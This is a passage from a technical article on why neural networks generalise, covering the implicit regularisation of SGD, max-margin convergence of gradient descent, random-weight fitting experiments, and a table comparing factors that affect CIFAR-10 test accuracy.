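The extra term penalises regions where the batches disagree about which way to go.

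This penalty comes from stepping on separate batches and does not depend on shuffling them. Smith and colleagues average over all orders of the batches, but they show that one pass through the batches in a fixed order, followed by a pass in reverse, gives the same result. This agrees with Geiping and colleagues' success with blocks that they never reshuffled.

Adding the penalty explicitly also raised test accuracy in Smith and colleagues' experiments with small step sizes. But the derivation assumes that mh is small. On CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128 and a step size of 0.1, mh is about 39, so the higher-order terms they drop may matter in practice.

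The form of the penalty depends on the optimiser. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) finds that the corresponding term for Adam uses a different measure of the gradient's size and typically works against shrinking the gradient.

### Large margins and short weights

In linear regression, gradient noise can have no effect on training or test error. Suppose a model with two weights must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Every gradient step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2), so gradient descent from the origin ends at (1, 2), the shortest exact fit. From (3, 0) it ends at (3.4, 0.8), which fits equally well but would give different predictions on other inputs.

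With more examples, each step is a combination of the input vectors, whether it uses one example or all of them. If an exact fit exists and the steps are small enough, SGD and full-batch gradient descent therefore converge to the same one from the same starting point, and that starting point determines which fit they reach.

Soudry and colleagues studied linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy on data that a linear classifier can separate. They proved that full-batch gradient descent with a small enough step size converges in direction to the classifier with the largest margin, whatever the initial weights. After many steps t, the weights grow roughly as log t times the max-margin direction.

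This happens because the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient late in training. With an exponential loss, an example with margin 5 contributes about 150 times as much to the gradient as one with margin 10, so the weights keep turning towards the hardest examples.

The error in the direction shrinks only as 1/log t, so halving the error left after 10,000 steps takes about 100 million steps. This may be why test accuracy can keep improving after training error reaches zero. The result is specific to gradient descent, because other optimisers, such as Adam, can change the bias.

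Poggio and colleagues claimed in *Theory IIIb* that deep networks behave similarly once they classify the training set correctly. They replace the network near a solution with its linear approximation, in which each layer converges to a minimum-norm solution. They extend this result to the original network using the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which relates a system near certain equilibria to its linear approximation. Cross-entropy has no equilibrium at finite weights, so they add a small weight decay and let it shrink to zero.

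The paper only sketches a proof of the lemma that justifies this step. The Hartman–Grobman theorem matches the two systems up to a continuous distortion, which need not preserve the length of the weights. The theorem also requires smooth nonlinearities, and the result does not hold for squared loss in deep networks.

Even if the argument is right, it applies only near one solution and does not determine which solution training will reach. Liu and colleagues' two ResNet-18 networks had the same data and optimiser but remained nearly 29 points apart. If deep networks do converge towards large margins regardless of where they start, they did so too slowly to matter in those runs.

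### Drawing weights at random until they fit

The network itself may be biased towards functions that do well on new data, whatever the optimiser. Chiang and colleagues tested this without training, by drawing random weights and keeping the networks with low training loss. According to *Neural Redshift* (2024), these networks also did well on test data. If so, neither noise nor gradient descent is necessary for a good solution, at least on problems small enough for this method.

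Drawing networks at random until one fits the training data only works on very small problems. A classifier that guessed between two classes would fit 16 images once in about 65,000 draws, and 100 images once in about 10³⁰. Real networks can fit the data more often than this if they favour functions that match the labels, but nobody could use the method on all of CIFAR-10. Results on small problems therefore don't show that random draws would match trained networks on a full dataset.

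*Neural Redshift* accepts Chiang and colleagues' experiment but attributes the result to how the architecture turns weights into functions, whereas they attributed it to the loss landscape. Random weights in common architectures mostly give simple functions, so a random network that fits the data is usually simple too. As evidence, *Neural Redshift* reports that the result held when cross-entropy was replaced with squared error, but disappeared in an "unbiased learner" architecture. Bad solutions with low loss still exist, but random draws are unlikely to find them.

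Wu and colleagues claimed that good solutions have much larger basins of attraction than bad ones, so a random start almost always lands in a good basin. They found bad solutions only by adding deliberately misleading data to the training set. However, their evidence for the basin sizes is that random starts lead to good solutions, which is the fact they wanted to explain. They also proved a bound on how strongly the output varies with the input in networks with one hidden layer. The bound is low when the weights are small and the solution is flat, but it does not show that flat basins are larger.

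### How much each choice matters

All the networks in the table were trained on CIFAR-10 and reached at least 99.99% training accuracy, so the experiments above allow a rough comparison of what else changes test accuracy.

| What differed | Worse case | Better case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, about 1.7 million weights each | 52.4% (fully connected) | 85.8% (Inception) | Zhang, Bengio and colleagues |
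| Start, ResNet-18 | 56.0% (after random labels) | 84.8% (random) | Liu and colleagues |
| Distribution of the random start, ResNet-18 | 79.1% (uniform from 0 to 1) | 84.6% (Gaussian) | Wu and colleagues |
| Data augmentation, ResNet-18 | 84.8% (without) | 93.4% (with) | Liu and colleagues |
| Batch size, deep convolutional network | 87.3% (5,000 images) | 89.2% (256 images) | Keskar and colleagues |

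Batch size made the smallest difference, and it is the only row that changes the amount of gradient noise. The comparison is somewhat biased against noise, because nobody would choose some of the worse cases in practice, and Keskar and colleagues used Adam. Geiping and colleagues' runs on fixed images showed that step size also matters, so a drop in test accuracy after switching to full-batch training can't be attributed to the missing noise unless the step size has been retuned.

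Changing the random seed has little effect on average accuracy. Liu and colleagues' five ordinary runs had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. But networks with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Two networks with 84.8% accuracy each misclassify about 1,500 of the 10,000 test images, so they disagree on about 3,000 if their mistakes do not overlap. On inputs unlike the test set, even average accuracy may differ between runs. Neither zero training error nor the choice of batch size guarantees a particular behaviour on new inputs, so anyone who needs that behaviour has to test the trained network for it, preferably over several starts.
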